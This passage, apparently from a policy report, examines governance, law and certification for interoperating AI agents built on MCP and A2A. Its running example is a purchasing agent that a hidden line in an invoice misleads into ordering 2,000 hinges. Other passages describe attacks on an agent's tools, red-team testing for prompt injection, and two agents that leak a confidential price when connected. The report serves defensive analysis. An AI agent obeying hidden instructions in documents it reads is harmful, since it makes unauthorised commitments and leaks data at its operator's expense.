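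This arrangement prevents Google, which created A2A, from deciding alone. But it gives no vote to the furniture maker and its supplier, who would be harmed by a gap such as the conversation without an owner. They can comment publicly on proposals, and A2A's *Extension and Protocol Binding Governance* lets anyone publish an extension without the committee's approval.

The eight seats were meant for a start-up phase. Under the charter, the committee chooses a lasting arrangement, such as elections, to begin 18 months after the project started or at another time it picks. Counting from A2A's transfer to the Linux Foundation in June 2025, the 18 months end in December 2026.

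On 17 August 2026, A2A moved from the Linux Foundation's general portfolio into the Agentic AI Foundation (AAIF). This was a smaller change than Google's original donation because A2A stayed within the Linux Foundation. AAIF argues that direct competitors will support a shared protocol only if none of them controls it. The case of MCP suggests that this condition is too strict, since competitors including OpenAI and Google back AAIF, which hosts MCP, even though Anthropic's employees hold the vetoes.

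### The influence of software makers

Most developers never read a specification. They install a library and get whichever rules it implements. An MCP proposal can become final before any official library supports it, so a rule may exist for months without protecting many users. Product developers may also have to add their own checks, as they did when Anthropic left the libraries unchanged in the dispute over launch commands.

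Companies with popular applications can also shape a standard before anyone votes on it. Nalley, an AWS employee who chairs AAIF's board, describes how OpenAI and Anthropic developed MCP Apps together, partly from OpenAI's software kit. ChatGPT and Claude both supported the result, which gave other developers a strong reason to adopt it. A small company with an equally good design couldn't have offered them as large an audience.

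Large companies have also influenced how long MCP keeps old features. At a maintainers' meeting in New York in March 2026, they complained that supporting past versions forever was "corrosive tech debt". Delimarsky (2026) cites that complaint in *Specification Feature Lifecycle and Deprecation Policy* as one reason for a new policy on removing features.

### Twelve months' warning

Before this policy, MCP's maintainers handled each removal differently. In March 2025 they added support for sending requests in batches, then removed it that June without a warning period. In the same March release they deprecated an older HTTP transport, meaning developers should stop using it, but set no date for its removal.

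Under the policy, a deprecated feature must stay in the specification for at least twelve months after the release that first marks it as deprecated. Delimarsky chose twelve months to cover two release cycles, one for libraries to support the replacement and another for developers to switch. Removal is never automatic, so the maintainers can keep a feature longer.

The disadvantage is that features with known security problems also stay. The July 2026 release deprecated dynamic registration, which lets an unknown client register itself. This feature caused the most common flaw in the login systems that Zhou and colleagues tested. Because removal requires twelve months' warning and releases come every six months, the release planned for September 2027 is the earliest that could remove it.

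The Model Context Protocol allows a shorter wait of at least 90 days when a feature poses an "active security risk". To qualify, the risk must be supported by a published security advisory or evidence of real attacks, and there must be no way to reduce it while keeping the feature. Dynamic registration probably doesn't qualify, because a server can restrict return addresses and still support dynamic registration.

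Ninety days is still a long time during an attack, but removing a feature from the specification sooner wouldn't stop the attack, because installed programs would go on using the feature and libraries may keep supporting it. An operator who needs protection the same day has to turn the feature off or install a repaired library.

Developers can also miss the warning if a library supports only the newest version of MCP, because someone who rarely updates may go straight from a version without the warning to one without the feature. Delimarsky suggests that the leading official libraries should support every version released in at least the previous twelve months.

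The Model Context Protocol maintainers did not apply this policy to their largest change. The release that introduced the policy also removed sessions and the opening handshake without a deprecation period. The maintainers say the redesign "needed a clean break" and that they do not intend such changes to be the norm.

### NIST and the older standards bodies

The US standards institute NIST has chosen to support industry's protocols instead of writing its own. Its Center for AI Standards and Innovation launched the AI Agent Standards Initiative on 17 February 2026. NIST's *Announcing the "AI Agent Standards Initiative" for Interoperable and Secure Innovation* sets out three strands of work:

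- helping industry develop standards for agents, and promoting US leadership in international standards bodies
- supporting open-source protocols that their communities develop and maintain
- researching the security and identity of agents

NIST asked for information on agent security by 9 March and comments on a concept paper, *AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, by 2 April. The paper covers some of the hardest problems for connected agents, such as how a supplier can tell which employee an agent acts for. NIST also planned meetings from April on what keeps particular industries from adopting AI. In October the Agentic AI Foundation announced that NIST had become an Associate Member, a status that lets it take part in technical work but not vote.

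One of the initiative's aims is "cementing U.S. dominance at the technological frontier", which is in tension with developing protocols for everyone. The Chinese companies Huawei and Ant Group are Gold members of AAIF, and Alibaba, also Chinese, contributed its software for running agents' code in a sandbox. If the U.S. and China promoted separate protocols, a European furniture maker with suppliers in both countries might have to support both.

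The IETF and the W3C already supply parts of MCP, including the issuer check and the trace format that connects log records. An IETF standard, such as the one by Meyer zu Selhausen and Fett, has gone through public review and been approved by the organisation's steering group. Syed's draft on MCP security doesn't have that standing, because anyone can submit a draft.

Borrowing established login standards saves work, but the Model Context Protocol project acknowledges that its rules still assume "a person with a browser at consent time". The project plans to work with two IETF groups on tokens for agents that act while the user is absent or pass narrower permissions to helpers. Those tokens could carry much of the information the haulier's agent needs in the delivery example.

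### One protocol or several?

IBM's Agent Communication Protocol has merged into A2A, and MCP and A2A now share a foundation. Having fewer protocols reduces duplicated work on security. If A2A's committee fixes the eleven weaknesses that Lotfi and colleagues found, every agent that adopts the new version benefits. Less popular protocols get less scrutiny. Existing studies of ANP and Agora, for example, lack rigorous security tests.

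Shared libraries are risky because everyone who uses them inherits the same mistakes. The session flaw in MCP's Python library affected servers built by unrelated developers, who all had to upgrade. Launch commands are a stronger example, because the official libraries for every language accepted them without a warning.

Coding mistakes and gaps in a protocol's specification need different remedies. Having separately written libraries for one protocol makes it less likely that a coding mistake affects everyone. But careful developers will all reproduce a gap in the specification, so only a different protocol or a safeguard outside the protocol, such as a fixed check on orders, would help.

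Running several protocols has its own drawback, since each translation between them can lose or change information. For example, a stranger's request sent over Agora can reach the next agent through A2A labeled as a known partner's request. Nobody has measured how often this happens.

Library developers have to maintain separate code for MCP's local and remote transports, and servers have to check each remote request's headers against its body. Model Context Protocol lists both as problems and proposes that local servers use HTTP as well. Keeping two versions of the same information consistent already causes trouble within one protocol, so translating between protocols that handle trust differently is likely to be harder.

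The case for a single standard is therefore strongest for information that must pass intact through a chain of companies, such as who asked for an order and what each agent may do. The furniture maker, supplier and haulier can use different libraries and models, but they need the same format for that information.

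## What public guidance and law require

Suppose a hidden line in an invoice leads the purchasing agent to order 2,000 hinges instead of 200. The supplier delivers them, and the furniture maker doesn't want to pay for the extra 1,800.

Several parties helped cause the mistake. The model's developer released a model that followed the hidden line. The kit's maintainers supplied a loop with no default check on quantities. The operator of the archive server returned the invoice without marking it as outside text. The supplier accepted an order ten times the usual size, and may also have written the hidden line. The furniture maker let the agent place orders of any size.

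### Does the order bind the furniture maker?

Laws on automated contracts predate language models and tend to put the risk on the company that uses the software. In the United States, the E-SIGN Act of 2000 prevents courts from rejecting a contract solely because an "electronic agent" formed it, as long as the agent's action is legally attributable to the company. Article 48 of China's E-Commerce Law, in force since 2019, makes a contract binding on the party whose automated system concluded it. Legislators did not write these laws with software in mind that a stranger can redirect by putting instructions in a document such as an invoice.

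In the EU, the validity of AI agents' actions depends mostly on national contract law, though EU contract law also plays a part. Hacker and Holweg analyse their validity under EU contract law in *A pragmatic approach to regulating AI agents*.

The United Nations' trade law commission addressed unexpected orders in a 2024 model law, which is not binding unless a country adopts it. Under one provision, the supplier could not rely on the order if the furniture maker could not reasonably have expected it and the supplier knew, or should have known, that it was unexpected. An order ten times the usual size might be enough to alert the supplier, or it might only suggest that the customer's business is growing.

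If the furniture maker has to pay, it can try to recover the money from the other parties. Its chances depend on its contracts, what counts as reasonable care, and any legal duties each party has.

### What security agencies advise

In May 2026 the US National Security Agency published *Model Context Protocol (MCP)*, which gives advice on using MCP in sensitive systems. It argues that MCP has spread faster than its security model has developed, so safety depends on "implementation discipline rather than protocol guarantees".

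One of its main concerns is that MCP makes authorisation optional. Many servers accept requests without a login, and those that require one often don't distinguish users who may read records from users who may delete them. MCP also doesn't require tokens to expire or servers to replace them regularly. In one example, users gave MCP tools blanket access to their accounts on GitHub, a code hosting service, so a malicious tool could copy text from a private project into a public one. The July revision of MCP still only recommends authorisation.

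The NSA also warns that MCP does not stop a repeated request from taking effect again. It recommends adding expiry times and replay protection to messages, and signing sensitive ones, so that a server can reject a copy that an attacker sends later. These measures help less when the agent retries after a broken connection, because it may sign a new, valid request for the same order. The server still needs an idempotency key to recognise the repeat.

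Other parts of the advice are easier to apply. A company can run its own server for private data, limit outgoing traffic to listed addresses, and scan its network for unapproved MCP servers. The warnings about hijacked sessions now matter mainly for connections that use older versions of MCP.

On 1 May, the US cybersecurity agency CISA released guidance with the NSA and agencies from Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the UK (CISA, 2026). The guidance, *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (Australian Signals Directorate, 2026), recommends using agents only for low-risk tasks that don't involve sensitive data.

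In one of its scenarios, a company gives a purchasing agent broad access to finances, email and contracts, and reviews those permissions only once. Other agents come to trust its output. An attacker then takes over one of the agent's minor tools, changes contracts and approves payments. The logs look normal because every action comes from a trusted agent.

Singapore allows more room for riskier uses. Its digital ministry, MDDI, announced a framework on 22 January 2026 in *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026). The current version, *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from the media and technology regulator IMDA, advises companies to base their controls on how much harm an action could do and whether they could undo it.

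The software company Dayos, one of the framework's case studies, applies this to IT requests. Its agent handles the 60% that are minor and reversible, such as password resets, and a reviewer checks a sample every two weeks. For another 30%, the agent proposes a fix and an engineer decides. The agent is not used for the remaining 10%, which include changes to security settings.

| | NSA | Australian Signals Directorate and partners | IMDA |
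|---|---|---|---|
| Identity | Record the identities behind every tool call | Give each agent its own keys and refuse any agent that is not in a trusted registry | Tie each agent's unique identity to a person, department or supervising agent |
| Permissions | Block access to files and networks that a server does not need | Check permissions at every request and issue credentials for high-impact actions only when needed | Never give an agent more authority than the person it acts for, and generally don't let it transfer that authority |
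| Oversight | Send logs to the security team's monitoring systems | Let designers or operators, not the agent, decide which actions need approval | Require approval for high-stakes, irreversible or unusual actions, and audit whether the reviewers are effective |

The joint guidance also suggests having several agents approve actions with moderate stakes. This safeguard is weaker if the agents run on the same model, because a single line of hidden text may mislead them all.

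None of this guidance is law. The joint guidance includes a notice that it is not legal advice. Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI* explains that Singapore's framework is voluntary, but companies remain legally accountable for what their agents do. A court might still use such guidance to judge whether a company took reasonable care, and a customer can make it binding through a contract. Governments can also set standards for their own use of agents, as Australia's Digital Transformation Agency (2026) did in June.

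Advice from a regulator that enforces a law carries more weight. *AI Agents Under EU Law*, by the newsletter writer adamleonsmith, reports that Spain's data protection authority issued 71 pages of guidance on 18 February 2026, which adopted a "rule of 2". In the version Meta proposed in 2025, an agent without human supervision should have at most two of three abilities: reading untrusted material, accessing private data or sensitive systems, and changing things or communicating with outsiders. The purchasing agent has all three, so an employee would have to supervise it under this rule.

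### How the EU AI Act divides duties

Three EU laws affect connected agents most directly. The AI Act regulates AI systems and models, the Cyber Resilience Act sets security requirements for digital products, and the revised Product Liability Directive covers compensation for harm from defective products. The official texts give these dates:

| Law | Already applies | Still to come |
|---|---|---|
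| AI Act, as amended in July 2026 | Most rules, since 2 August 2026 at the latest | 2 December 2027: listed high-risk uses, such as hiring. 2 August 2028: high-risk AI in regulated products |
| Cyber Resilience Act | Reporting of exploited flaws, since 11 September 2026 | 11 December 2027: the main security requirements |
| Revised Product Liability Directive | Not yet | Products that manufacturers put on the market after 9 December 2026 |

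The AI Act has no separate category for agents. The European Commission's *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?* explains that the existing definitions of an AI system and a general-purpose model cover them, though the Commission calls its thinking on agents "only preliminary".

A deployer is an organisation that uses an AI system under its own authority. A provider develops a system, or has someone develop it, and sells it or puts it into service under its own name. The furniture maker is a deployer if it buys a finished purchasing agent, and probably the provider as well if it builds the agent with a kit.

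The model's developer has separate duties. According to the Commission, a model's autonomy and use of tools can be factors in whether it poses "systemic risk". If it does, the developer must manage its risks, including those from its use in agents.

The Act's strictest rules for AI systems apply to high-risk uses. The European Commission's examples include systems that assess whether someone can get a job, a loan or a medical treatment. Ordering 2,000 hinges is probably not a high-risk use, so most of these rules would not apply.

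Suppose the furniture maker uses the same agent to rank job applicants. Under the European Commission's *Article 25*, a company that changes a system's purpose in a way that makes it high-risk becomes its provider. The original provider must then supply technical documentation, disclose known limitations and failures, and give access for testing, unless it clearly specified that nobody should turn the system into a high-risk one. A vendor can do that with a sentence in its terms, so many probably will.

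Article 25 also requires the provider of a high-risk system to have a written agreement with each supplier of models, tools, services or components. The agreement must specify the information and technical access the provider needs to comply with the Act. A company that sells access to an MCP server for checking applicants' qualifications would need such an agreement. Developers who publish an MCP library under a free and open-source licence would not, but the exemption does not cover general-purpose models.

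These duties are also postponed, because Article 25 is in the part of the Act on high-risk systems. The amending law, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), attributes the delay to late technical standards and slow preparations by national authorities. It also narrows what counts as a safety component in a regulated product. An AI system that stops a saw when a hand comes too close has a safety function, but one that only makes the saw more efficient does not.

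Transparency rules already apply. AAIF's *The EU AI Act and the new rules for building AI agents* states that people must know when they are dealing with AI. If the purchasing agent emails a salesperson, it should identify itself as AI unless that is obvious. This duty probably would not apply to two agents that exchange messages only with each other.

### Protocol software and defective products

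The Cyber Resilience Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/2847, requires manufacturers to sell software with secure default settings and to fix vulnerabilities throughout a support period. A commercial kit that signed in every visitor as a superuser, as Langflow did by default before version 1.13.0, would probably violate the requirement for secure defaults. Manufacturers must also take due care when they use third-party components, so a company that sells an MCP host could not defend an unsafe launch command just because the official library accepted it.

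The Act largely exempts free software that nobody supplies as a business. However, it creates lighter duties for an "open-source software steward", an organisation that gives lasting support to open-source software intended for commercial use. The foundation that hosts MCP and A2A probably qualifies as a steward of the libraries it supports. A steward must have a cybersecurity policy, cooperate with authorities and, to the extent that it helps develop the software, report flaws that attackers are exploiting. Authorities cannot fine a steward for breaking these rules.

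The Act covers software, not written specifications. Sellers of A2A products must make them secure even if A2A's rules don't state who owns a conversation. The Act covers a remote service only if a product needs it to work and the product's manufacturer is responsible for it. The supplier's agent is probably outside the Act's scope because it runs as an independent service on the supplier's own computers.

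Under the revised Product Liability Directive, Directive (EU) 2024/2853, software is a product whether customers install it or use it over the internet. Manufacturers are liable for defects even if they were not negligent, but only individuals can claim. They can claim for injury, damage to property that they don't use purely for work, and loss of data that they don't use for work at all. The furniture maker therefore cannot claim under the Directive for its unwanted hinges.

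It could help the furniture maker's customers. If another company's agent invents strength test results, the furniture maker relies on them, and a door falls on a customer, the customer can claim compensation from the furniture maker as the door's manufacturer. The furniture maker then has to recover the money from the agent's operator under their contract or national law.

According to a newsletter post by adamleonsmith, a breach of the AI Act's accuracy requirement is strong evidence of a defect. But that requirement covers only high-risk systems and does not apply until December 2027 at the earliest.

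### An agent found at run time

Responsibility is least clear when an agent finds another agent during a task. Suppose the furniture maker's purchasing agent discovers a new supplier in a directory and sends it confidential drawings. The supplier's agent shares them with a haulier's agent, which leaks them. The furniture maker has no contract with the haulier and may not know it was involved.

The furniture maker does not control the haulier's agent, so it is hard to say that the furniture maker uses that agent "under its authority". The haulier is the more plausible deployer. CERRE's *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain* (2026) argues more broadly that real supply chains are often more complex and changeable than the roles in the AI Act.

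The problem is harder when one agent puts another to a high-risk use. For example, a recruiting agent might find an agent that summarises text and ask it to rank job applicants, which the summarising agent's provider never intended. The company that runs the recruiting agent may then have changed the other system's purpose and become its provider, although no employee decided this. The two companies would also have no written agreement, because their agents had connected only seconds earlier.

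According to *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026), a legal analysis, a provider's most basic task is to list everything its agent can do outside the company, along with the agent's data flows and connected systems. A provider cannot list other agents that its own agent has not yet discovered, so it would have to limit discovery to approved partners. The analysis also concludes that high-risk agents cannot currently meet the EU AI Act's requirements if their behaviour drifts in ways that nobody can trace.

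The Act can also apply when the remote agent's provider is outside the EU, if people in the EU use the agent's output. Mishcon de Reya's *What the EU's final AI transparency guidelines mean for providers and deployers* reports an exception under which unforeseeable use alone should not trigger the transparency duties. A company that publishes an agent card for anyone to find will struggle to argue that it could not foresee foreign customers, but the authorities will decide.

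The guidance includes cautious ways to handle these uncertainties. Under the joint agencies' advice, a company would refuse any unregistered agent. The drug company MSD, another of IMDA's case studies, goes further and by default confines outside vendors' agents to those vendors' own platforms. Both approaches reduce the risk but give up much of the benefit of letting agents find new partners.

### Contracts, liability or direct regulation

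Contracts suit companies that deal with each other regularly. The furniture maker and its supplier know what a normal order looks like, so they can agree that any order above 500 hinges needs a phone call. They can also agree who pays if an agent makes a mistake. IMDA advises companies to clarify security, performance and data protection in their contracts, and to reconsider using an agent if gaps remain.

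But a small company has little power to negotiate with a large model developer, and its contract with a supplier does not bind the haulier. Standard terms could reduce the cost of making agreements. Article 25 allows the EU's AI Office to publish voluntary terms, but only for contracts between providers of high-risk systems and their suppliers.

Liability law can help people who have no contract to rely on. It also gives companies a reason to prevent harm in ways that a regulator might not think of. Since January 2026, California has barred companies that develop, modify or use AI from arguing in their defence that the AI caused the harm autonomously. In September 2025, US Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley proposed a federal law that would treat AI systems as products for liability purposes.

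A claimant usually still has to show what went wrong. The joint guidance warns that when several agents contribute to a payment, incomplete logs can make it hard to tell which one caused the error. If the chain of agents spans three companies, the injured party may not have access to any of the logs. A successful claim is also worth little if the responsible operator has disappeared or has no money.

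Regulation can require protection before anyone suffers harm, and buyers don't have to negotiate for it. This especially helps with unsafe defaults, because most buyers never inspect a kit's code. But regulation can be uneven in what it covers. China's 2023 rules on generative AI apply to services for the public in China, so they can cover a shopping assistant but not an agent that a company uses only internally. Detailed rules can also take a long time to come into force, as the EU's postponement shows.

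Hacker and Holweg argue that oversight should shift towards the orchestration layer, where agents' actions are coordinated. This makes sense inside one company, which can set rules for all its agents at that layer. An order that passes between the furniture maker, the supplier and the haulier has no single orchestration layer, so a regulator would have to divide the duties among the three.

Teichmann (2026), in *General-Purpose AI under the EU AI Act*, allocates duties according to principles that include control, foreseeability and benefit. By those principles, the furniture maker should bear most of the loss if an outsider forged the invoice. It benefits from the agent, could foresee a wrong order and could have capped the quantity, whereas the model's developer had no way to know how many hinges the furniture maker normally buys. The supplier should bear the loss if it wrote the hidden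 line, and perhaps part of the loss if it ignored an obvious warning. The kit's maintainers would bear more responsibility if the furniture maker had set a cap and a flaw in the kit had let the order exceed it.

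## What certification of interoperating agents could establish

Most buyers cannot test another company's agent, so they may look for a certificate. A certificate for an agent that offers strength tests for hinges might mean that the agent's messages follow A2A, that an auditor reviewed its operator's policies, or that a tester tried and failed to make it leak drawings. Each of these claims needs separate evidence.

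| What the certificate covers | Test | Who signs | What a pass supports | What should void it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conformance to a protocol | Send standard messages and compare the replies with the specification | Library maintainers or a test laboratory | The program exchanges messages correctly | A new version of the program or protocol |
| A server or package | Review the code and its dependencies, and attack its inputs | A security laboratory | The tester found no flaws of certain kinds in this build | A change to the code or a dependency, or a newly found flaw |
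| An agent version | Attack the agent with its real tools, instructions and permissions | An independent tester | This configuration resisted those attacks | A new model, instruction, tool or permission |
| The organisation that runs the agent | Audit policies, records and staff practice | An accredited certification body | The organisation has a working process for managing risks | A failed follow-up audit or a change in what the organisation does |
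| A combination of agents | Connect the agents and follow data between them | A tester with access to all of them | These agents kept within the tested limits when connected this way | A change to any of the agents or connections |

Existing certification schemes concentrate on protocols, single agents and organisations. None of the main ones certifies a chain of agents run by several companies, such as the furniture maker, its supplier and the haulier.

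### MCP's conformance tests

MCP's maintainers publish a suite of tests that check whether a program follows the specification. Library developers have to translate the specification's English text into code, and Model Context Protocol's *Conformance Tests Required for Final SEPs* explains that tests sometimes reveal differences between two libraries whose developers both claim compliance.

The results help determine an official library's tier. Model Context Protocol's *SDK Tiers* requires a Tier 1 library to pass every applicable test and fix critical bugs within seven days. Tier 2 requires an 80% pass rate and allows two weeks for critical bugs, while Tier 3 has no minimum. A security flaw counts as critical if its severity is 7.0 or higher, so the session flaw in the Python library, rated 7.1, would qualify.

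The pass rate leaves out skipped, pending and disputed tests, as well as tests of experimental features, so a library can score 100% without passing the whole suite. No tier requires support for extensions such as MCP Apps. Maintainers run the tests on their own libraries, but the tests are public, so others can repeat them. A working group assigns the tiers and can move a library down after four weeks of continuous failures.

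A single grade can also hide large differences within a library. Model Context Protocol announced that the Ruby library had reached Tier 1 with a perfect score on both versions of the specification that count toward the grade. The PHP library passed all 67 server tests but was still in Tier 3 in August 2026. It passed only 10 of 50 client tests and failed 38 of 39 scored login scenarios, according to Model Context Protocol's *SDK Tier Target (SEP-1730)*. On these results, the furniture maker could consider the PHP library for the archive server, but not for a client that has to log in.

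Developers can run the same suite on a single server. *Conformance evidence*, a file in one MCP project's package, records the exact version of the test program, a fingerprint of the source code and the time of the run. The project's developers call this "reproducible evidence, not certification". If the fingerprint changes, readers know that the results no longer apply.

Passing such tests is weak evidence of security. The attacks in the A2ABreak study broke none of the protocol's rules, and a general test cannot detect whether a server checks who owns a state handle.

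### AIUC-1 and the testing of agents

AIUC-1 comes closest to certifying an agent version. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a start-up that also sells insurance for agents, launched the standard in 2025. According to Zeltser's *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*, it has more than 50 controls, on matters including security, reliability and harm to society.

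An outside auditor reviews the evidence for these controls. According to the audit firm Sensiba, this evidence includes production code, configuration and logs. AIUC tests the agent with attacks such as prompt injections and attempts to trigger unauthorised tool calls, and then decides whether to issue the certificate. The whole process takes four to eight weeks for most organisations, according to *What is AIUC-1?* (Sigman, 2026). AIUC repeats its technical tests every quarter, and the auditor returns every year.

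The standard includes several controls that would suit the purchasing agent, such as a list of approved tools, limits on transaction value and a log of tool calls. But AIUC's *Response to Consultation*, sent to the Financial Stability Board in July 2026, describes human approval for sensitive actions as a supplemental control and mechanisms for human intervention as optional. Two certified agents may therefore have met different requirements.

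Company announcements name at least eight certificate holders: KPMG, Fin, Harvey, Cursor and Lovable (KPMG, 2026), Fieldguide and BlackLine (CPA Practice Advisor, 2026), and the voice company ElevenLabs. Schellman, Sigman's employer, was the first accredited auditor. Sensiba and Coalfire (2026) have provisional accreditation, and BSI offers an audit of operational controls (*AIUC Agentic AI Certification*).

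KPMG's certificate covers one product, an agent platform called aIQ Capture, which went through more than 900 tests. Insurtech Insights' *ElevenLabs Secures AI Agent Insurance with AIUC-1 Certification* gives a figure of more than 5,000 simulations. More tests can support a stronger claim, but even a perfect score leaves room for failure. If an agent resists 900 independent attacks, the highest success rate q that is still compatible with the result, at 95% confidence, comes from

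(1 − q)⁹⁰⁰ = 0.05

which gives q ≈ 0.33%. At that rate, 1,000 further attacks would have about a 96% chance of at least one success. With 5,000 tests, the limit falls to 0.06%. Both limits assume that later attacks resemble the tested ones, which is optimistic.

A more serious problem is that AIUC writes the standard, accredits the auditors, tests the agents, issues the certificates and sells insurance that depends on them. According to Sigman, AIUC's staff also help customers fix gaps before the tests. Zeltser compares this arrangement to that of credit rating agencies, which took payment from the companies they rated and gave inflated ratings before the 2008 financial crisis. The vendor also chooses the auditor and which agent to submit for certification.

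AIUC's founders reply that they have a reason to be strict, since AIUC would lose money if certified agents caused losses. This incentive is real but covers only insured losses. If the purchasing agent leaked a supplier's prices, the supplier might have no claim under the policy, in which case AIUC would lose nothing.

In October 2026 the AICPA, the US accountants' institute, announced a joint certification with AIUC, according to *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification* (Bramwell, 2026). The institute already governs SOC 2, a widely used type of report on a service company's controls. Its involvement would answer Zeltser's criticism most fully if someone other than AIUC chose and supervised the auditors.

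### Certificates for organisations

ISO/IEC 42001 is an international standard for managing AI within an organisation, for example by deciding who assesses risks and approves changes. According to Sensiba's *ISO/IEC 42001 Certification*, auditors review the organisation's documents, check whether staff follow them and return every year. A certificate is evidence that the hinge supplier has a process for finding and fixing problems with its agent, but not that the agent would ignore a hidden instruction in an invoice.

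The certificate may also cover only part of a company. The one AWS obtained in November 2024 named four services, so it gave customers no information about AWS's other products.

In July 2025, eight months after AWS received its certificate, ISO/IEC (2025) published requirements for bodies that certify against ISO/IEC 42001. That November, the UK's national accreditation service approved its first body for this work, BSI, according to ITWeb's *BSI becomes first certification body accredited by UKAS, RvA to deliver certification* (2025). AIUC-1 has no comparable outside check on its auditors.

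There is no dependable count of ISO/IEC 42001 certificates. Global STD's *ISO Survey 2024* (2025) lists 96,709 certificates for the information security standard ISO/IEC 27001 but leaves out ISO/IEC 42001.

The Cloud Security Alliance, a non-profit, launched a related scheme called STAR for AI in October 2025. It uses 243 control objectives, according to Security Boulevard's *Frameworks Don’t Build Trust. Adoption Does* (2026). At Level 1, a company answers a questionnaire about its own controls, and can earn an extra badge if software validates its answers. Software can detect missing or inconsistent answers, but it cannot determine from a questionnaire whether the company does what it claims.

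Level 2 adds an independent assessment. At launch it required ISO/IEC 42001 certification, but Cloud Security Alliance's *Demonstrate Trusted AI Security with STAR for AI* now also offers a route through ISO/IEC 27001. BriefGlance's *Andesite AI Secures Cloud Security Alliance AI-STAR Level 2 Certification* called the security company Andesite the third in the world to reach Level 2, in January 2026.

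Since July, companies in the Alliance's public registry have also been able to display an AIUC-1 certificate there (Lagonsin, 2026, *Cloud Security Alliance adds AIUC-1 to STAR Registry*). This is convenient, but buyers now have to tell apart a questionnaire, an audit of the organisation and a test of one agent in the same listing.

### Attesting to an agent's skills

None of these certificates establishes that an agent can calculate how much weight a hinge will hold. An attestation from a specialist could fill that gap, as Lotfi and colleagues suggested for A2A. It might contain the following:

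```
{
  "attester":  "Fittings Test Institute",
  "agent_key": "(fingerprint of the agent's public key)",
  "build":     "(hash of the tested software and settings)",
  "skill":     "Estimate the load limit of steel hinges",
  "result":    "188 of 200 designs within 10% of measured strength",
  "expires":   "2027-02-02",
  "status":    "(where to check for withdrawal)",
  "signature": "(the institute's signature)"
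}
```

Before sending any drawings, the furniture maker's purchasing agent would check that:

1. the institute is on the furniture maker's own list of attesters for this kind of skill
2. the signature matches the institute's key on that list
3. the remote agent holds the private key that belongs to `agent_key`, so it cannot use a copy of another agent's attestation
4. the skill covers the job, since a test on steel hinges is poor evidence about brass ones
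5. the attestation has not expired and the institute has not withdrawn it

The `build` field is much harder to check. A2A lets an operator keep its software private, so the operator could have one version tested and run another. Some processors can sign a hash of the software they have loaded, which would expose the switch. But many agents call a model on another company's servers, and the hash would not cover changes to that model.

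If the operator switches to a model that fails the institute's test, the institute should withdraw the attestation. If clients check the attestation's status with the institute each time, the institute learns who is dealing with whom, and an outage at the institute stops the checks. The agent could instead present a status statement that the institute signed within the past day. Without a recent statement, the furniture maker should refuse to send confidential drawings but could still ask for a price list.

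Attestations may be unreliable because the attester sells them without doing the tests, or tests leniently because strict attesters lose customers. Benjamin Edelman studied a similar market in *Adverse Selection in Online "Trust" Certifications* (2009) and found that websites with a seal from TRUSTe were more than twice as likely to be untrustworthy as websites without one. TRUSTe's checks were lax, so untrustworthy sites could easily get the seal, and they had the most to gain from it.

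Clients can guard against this by occasionally sending a job with a known answer, such as finding the strength of a hinge they have already tested. If an attester's agents keep failing, the client can remove the attester from its list, which makes all its attestations useless to that client. Browser makers removed DigiNotar, a Dutch company that vouched for websites, from their lists in 2011 after intruders issued false certificates in its name.

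Requiring two attestations helps only if the attesters test in different ways. AIUC warns that relying on a few assurance providers or methods can lead to "correlated false confidence".

### Two agents that pass alone and leak together

Suppose the furniture maker has a records agent that reads supplier contracts and answers questions from the company's other agents. The company also has a publicity agent that writes posts for its website.

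A tester tries 500 ways to make the records agent send contracts outside the company, and all of them fail because the agent can reply only to other company agents. Another tester tries 500 ways to make the publicity agent reveal private records. These also fail, because that agent has no access to private records.

The company then connects the two agents. An employee asks the publicity agent for a post explaining why oak doors have become cheaper. The publicity agent asks the records agent, which correctly answers that Hinge Works cut its price from 2.40 to 1.90 per hinge. The publicity agent includes the figures in its post, and every rival supplier can now read a confidential price. No attacker was involved, and both agents behaved as they had in their tests.

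The records agent's test assumed that whatever it told another company agent would stay private. The publicity agent's test assumed that whatever it received was fit to publish. The connection is safe only if everyone who can read the post may also read the answer:

readers of the post ⊆ permitted readers of the answer

Here anyone can read the post, but only the furniture maker and Hinge Works may read the answer, so the condition fails.

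Daryl McCullough's *Noninterference and the Composability of Security Properties* (1988) demonstrates a deeper version of this problem, in which two systems each satisfy the same strict definition of security but still leak secrets when connected.

A simplified version of one example has two machines that count secret events and publicly announce whether the count is odd or even. Each machine also sends and receives secret signals at unpredictable times and includes them in its count, so its announcement alone reveals nothing about the secret inputs from its users. Once the machines are connected to exchange these signals, both count the same s signals. If their users have entered a and b secret inputs, the machines announce

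(a + s) mod 2 and (b + s) mod 2

An observer who adds the two announcements gets (a + b) mod 2, because 2s is always even. If one machine announces "odd" and the other "even", the observer knows that someone has entered a secret input.

McCullough's result applies only to certain security properties. The 1988 paper also defines a stricter property, restrictiveness, which connected systems have together if each has it alone. This is encouraging for certification because testing every combination of agents is impractical. Twenty agents form 190 pairs, 1,140 groups of three and more than a million groups of all sizes.

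A certifier could instead test whether each agent follows a rule designed for connected systems, such as the information-flow rule that data may go only to its permitted readers. If every agent enforced this rule, the confidential price would not reach the website, however many agents handled it. The rule would not stop subtler leaks, such as when an agent refuses to discuss a contract and an outsider guesses that it exists.

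The agents would also need a shared format for listing those readers, and each company would have to trust the others to enforce the rule. Protecting each agent separately is not enough, as Peters-Gill and colleagues found when data passed between agents that CaMeL protected. Certifying a combination of agents is therefore most realistic inside one company, where one tester can examine them all.

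### Certification in stages

Since no single test is sufficient, an agent's permissions could grow as evidence about it accumulates. For a new supplier's agent, the stages might be:

1. Conformance. Automatic tests check that the agent's messages, logins and error responses follow the protocol. Until it has passed further tests, it may only answer questions about public prices.
2. Adversarial testing. An independent tester attacks the agent with its real tools and permissions, and tests its connections to other agents. The tester reports how many attacks it tried and how many succeeded.
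3. Limited deployment. The agent may take orders of up to 200 hinges, and ordinary code enforces the limit. The companies raise it slowly, because even 300 orders without an error are compatible with an error rate of about 1%.
4. Incident reporting. The operator reports failures and near misses to its customers and to whoever issued the certificate.
5. Re-testing. Certain changes suspend the relevant part of the certificate until the agent passes again.

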